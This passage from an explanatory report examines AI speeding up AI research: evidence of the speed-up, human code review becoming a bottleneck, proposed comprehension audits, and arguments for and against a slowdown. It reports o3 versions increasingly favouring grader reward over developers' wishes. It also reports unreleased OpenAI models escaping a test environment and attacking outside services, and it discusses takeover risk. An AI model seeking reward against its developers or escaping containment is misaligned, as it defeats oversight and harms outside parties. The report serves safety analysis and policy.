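| OpenAI | About 1.2 times Epoch AI's industry estimate | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, to October 2026 | No significant speed-up | Google DeepMind |

In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than an index, though the newest models may have changed how much AI contributes since October. Using figures that OpenAI published in November, METR calculated that *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, had fallen about seven times faster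 since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This shows faster progress in one part of training at one company, but not how much of it AI caused.

### Why human review becomes the bottleneck

When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts determine the overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If review takes a share *r* of the time, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, then

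overall speed-up = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *s*).

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 20 of them for review, and AI makes everything except review 12 times faster. The project now takes about 27 hours, a speed-up of 3.75. Review takes up three quarters of that time instead of a fifth, so skipping it would make the project four times as fast again. A company in a race therefore has a much stronger reason to skip review than before, even though its staff are no more careless.

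The figure of 12 comes from informal polls at Anthropic, in which users of its most capable internal model estimated how much more productive it made them. People tend to overestimate such gains. Even if the figure were right, a 12-fold gain on 55% of the work, with no gain on the rest, would only double the overall speed.

Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and a retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His habits may not be typical of the company, but close reading still matters there. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports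 that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

### What public code shows about review

The leading AI companies don't publish data on how closely people review their code. Bodkin and colleagues therefore studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI use, and the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

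In April 2026, someone other than the author had reviewed 70.4% of the accepted changes with traces of AI and 78.5% of the others. This gap seems to come from certain high-volume projects, not from a general habit of accepting AI-written code without review. The averages count every change equally, so a few very busy repositories can dominate them. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of core contributors, the figures were 78.0% and 77.5%.

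Comments per line fell more consistently. By June 2026, reviewers made 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written changes as they had made on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Reviewers may have paid less attention, but the line counts also include automatically generated files, which need few comments. If a project produces three times as much code and gets half as many comments per line, its reviewers still write 50% more comments in total, so they may be working harder than before.

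The clearest warning comes from 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, usually with the help of automation. Their share of accepted changes rose from about 5% to 15%. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but only 24% in March 2026. Among repositories active throughout the study, the rate fell less, to about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much of this code AI wrote. The data show that the share of changes people review can fall as volume grows, but public projects differ from a company's private research, so the data don't show how much review OpenAI or Anthropic still does.

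### Whether an error passes to the next model

Faster research is dangerous only if something goes wrong and the next model inherits the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that today's rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers don't want, could compound as models build their successors.

One experiment shows a deviation growing within a single training run. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made GPT-4o flatter its users, a grader scores a model's answers. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it would choose. Later versions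 more often chose what the grader would reward.

The grader is a proxy, so an operator would expect this kind of drift from a strong optimiser. The experiment doesn't show that a model passes the tendency on to its successor. A model might do so if it wrote the next model's training tasks or grading rules, because it could reward the behaviour that had earned it high scores. But people or other models might catch the fault, and normal safety training might remove it.

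The factor by which an unwanted trait grows or shrinks from one model to the next is still unknown. A laboratory could estimate it by giving a small model a harmless quirk, having that model prepare training material for a second, and repeating this for several generations. Ordinary filtering may be enough if the quirk weakens each time, but if it strengthens, each new model needs a thorough check before it helps to train another.

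Outside reviewers have found that such checks are not yet reliable. In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report that covers misalignment. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The finding is worrying despite the low risk in July, because limited ability provides less assurance as models improve.

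Assessments of these systems can also come late. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have stronger protection against theft and to monitor all its AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. The company said in August that its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed this early warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, nearly four months after that date, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models.

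Rodriguez points out that each faster cycle leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build the next. Suppose the first cycle takes six months and each later one takes 20% less. A two-month safety review fits easily at first, but by the sixth cycle, about 20 months in, it would take longer than building the model. The review would then have to get faster, or the company would have to wait for it.

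### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which would make a company wait when its staff no longer understand their own work. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research and halt its use if those people could not explain it. The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, plans and experiments.

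Examiners first choose contributions to study, such as a new training method or a set of experiments. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sharp rise in output with fewer review comments. They study each one without telling the people who produced it, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to prepare.

The meeting lasts up to 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Contributors may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. Auditors ask how the system works, why the team designed it that way, and how it fails. They are testing what the team understood when it approved the work, so contributors must say if they learned an answer later. No member has to know every answer, provided the team as a whole does.

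Teams need to know their design, code and process thoroughly and understand their results well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers in general can't do that yet.

Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example. A team has built a tool that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the tool excludes runs that stop early. An auditor asks where this happens in the code. The team discovers that the tool instead fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether one ever has. The team fails, although people had reviewed every change and all the automated tests had passed.

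The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for filling a less important gap. A failure halts every release that depends on the work, including use inside the company, until the team shows it has closed the gap. An appeal does not lift the halt. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases. Individuals face no discipline, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they don't know.

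A team does not fail the audit for an honest mistake. In another fictional example, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result, draws a doubtful conclusion and reports it. The team passes with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer knows what happened and what remains unresolved. This keeps the audit focused on a single question, but it also means a team can pass even when its work is wrong.

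### What the audits would cost

If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>.

If the failure rate is 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The same chance takes 45 audits at a 5% failure rate and about 230 at 1%. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, with two auditors working full-time for about three months. Excluding the auditors' initial training, it would take about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours from the company's staff. In a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, those 150 hours would be about 0.03% of the researchers' working time over the three months.

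Such a pilot could reveal a widespread loss of understanding but would find few of the individual faults. Suppose the 1,000 researchers complete 6,000 contributions in the three months, and 600 of them would fail an audit. The 22 audits would find about two of these. The true failure rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%, so the laboratory would not know whether the problem was small or large. Auditing every contribution, at the same number of hours each, would take 270,000 hours and require about 540 full-time auditors. If AI doubled the number of contributions, the laboratory would need more auditors than researchers.

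The audits might also be too slow. With two audits a week and a 10% failure rate, auditors would wait an average of five weeks for the first failure. A new model can finish training in that time, and removing a fault that has shaped it may require retraining. Auditors should therefore concentrate on work about to enter a main training run.

No laboratory has tried comprehension audits, so the grading is untested. If a pilot found no gaps, staff might understand their work, or the questions might be too easy. The auditors would need rare expertise, and they would be harder to pressure if a common fund paid them, as with the factory auditors in Gujarat. The proposal still has an advantage over most measures of automation because it specifies in advance what result makes a company stop.

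### The case for slowing down

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, wants the government to limit the feedback loop directly. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would usually get a model before it started building successors, and people would have nine months to discover whether it was likely to sabotage research. The rule would slow explosive progress a great deal, but it would have little effect if AI speeds up research only slightly, because a nine-month-old model would then be almost as useful as the latest one. People who doubt that an explosion is coming could therefore accept the rule and expect it to slow research very little.

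Another of the group's options would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. They would publish the safety research, so that any company using it to improve its models would also help its rivals. The group admits that most of the extra time gained from a fixed percentage would come early, when models are less dangerous, and not later, when the time would be more valuable.

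The group would therefore prefer a cap on risk itself, set by outside assessors and perhaps averaging 1% a month for each company. Even under this cap, three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together have about a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The 1% figure is illustrative and based on the group's own estimate that going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Nobody has a tested method for measuring such risks, and an assessor who was wrong by a factor of ten might not find out in time.

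In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its best argument is that such tools take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of danger won't have them when it needs them. The signatories also see the research first-hand. But the letter doesn't specify when anyone should slow down, or by how much.

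The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found some support for the letter's claim that AI research is close to full automation, but found it much less certain how far automation would speed up progress. It noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP therefore proposes conditional thresholds, with the government and companies agreeing in advance which research activities could cause severe harm, and at what point. A company that crossed a threshold would have a reason to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing models.

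People who disagree about the future could accept such a plan, because it imposes little burden if the threshold is never reached. IFP also argues that without a plan, a frightened public might demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres. However, it is hard to tell in time whether a threshold has been crossed. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether models had crossed one that Anthropic had set for itself.

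Anthropic argues that companies need a way to slow down together, because if one laboratory stops alone, a less careful rival may take the lead. The company expects it would slow or pause if the other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wanted mandatory safety rules. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is consistent with its June statement, which made a slowdown depend on other developers joining in, but it shows that a conditional promise achieves little until the condition is met.

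### The case against slowing down

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed the September call. One argument against it is that a delay would postpone AI's benefits. If AI research would lead to a treatment that saves 50,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 50,000 more deaths. The harm from going faster is much less certain. Better models could also make AI safer, because a system that automates research can work on safety too. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building such a system. Gans argues that people learn about a technology's dangers mainly by using it. If that is true of AI, a pause would also delay some of the evidence they need.

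A slowdown might also fail if only honest companies complied. Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

OpenAI's experience in July and August shows that limiting some models' training can shift computing power to other models, even in a company that wants to comply. Unreleased models had broken out of a restricted test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on its Astra models. In the following week, the computing power they used for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The pause shows that a company can stop a dangerous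 activity quickly, but the shift to other models shows that a rule also has to specify where the computing power should go, as the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would.

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that a late treatment still arrives, while people may never recover from losing control of AI. If eight billion lives are at stake, a delay that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points would save 80,000 lives on average, more than the 50,000 lost. But no one can tell a reduction that small from none, so the calculation can justify almost any delay. The argument for slowing is stronger if it rests on risks large enough to estimate.

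### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether the speed-up will continue. If review, computing power or human judgement limits research, a company might double its pace and then level off, giving existing safeguards time to catch up. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, though the company redacted the details. Regular figures from several laboratories, covering unreleased models too, would help outsiders tell whether research is still accelerating or has levelled off.

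The sides also differ on how long the United States could wait without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers rely partly on copying American models and methods. If so, the United States could slow down alone for a while and speed up again if its lead shrank too far. If China could keep advancing without American work to copy, the United States would lose its lead sooner under the same policy. Better security at American companies would reduce the copying in either case.

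Engineers can test whether verification works. IFP recommends building a data centre whose uses outsiders could fully verify, and the AI Futures Project wants auditors inside companies to practise checking how those companies use their computing power. If a company could hide a large training run during such a trial, an international agreement would be hard to trust.

It is less clear what people would do with the extra time. A year's delay is worth more if researchers can solve safety problems with existing models than if they need stronger ones. In one small experiment on this, Anthropic asked teams of its agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing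 power. This suggests that existing models can speed up some safety research. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.
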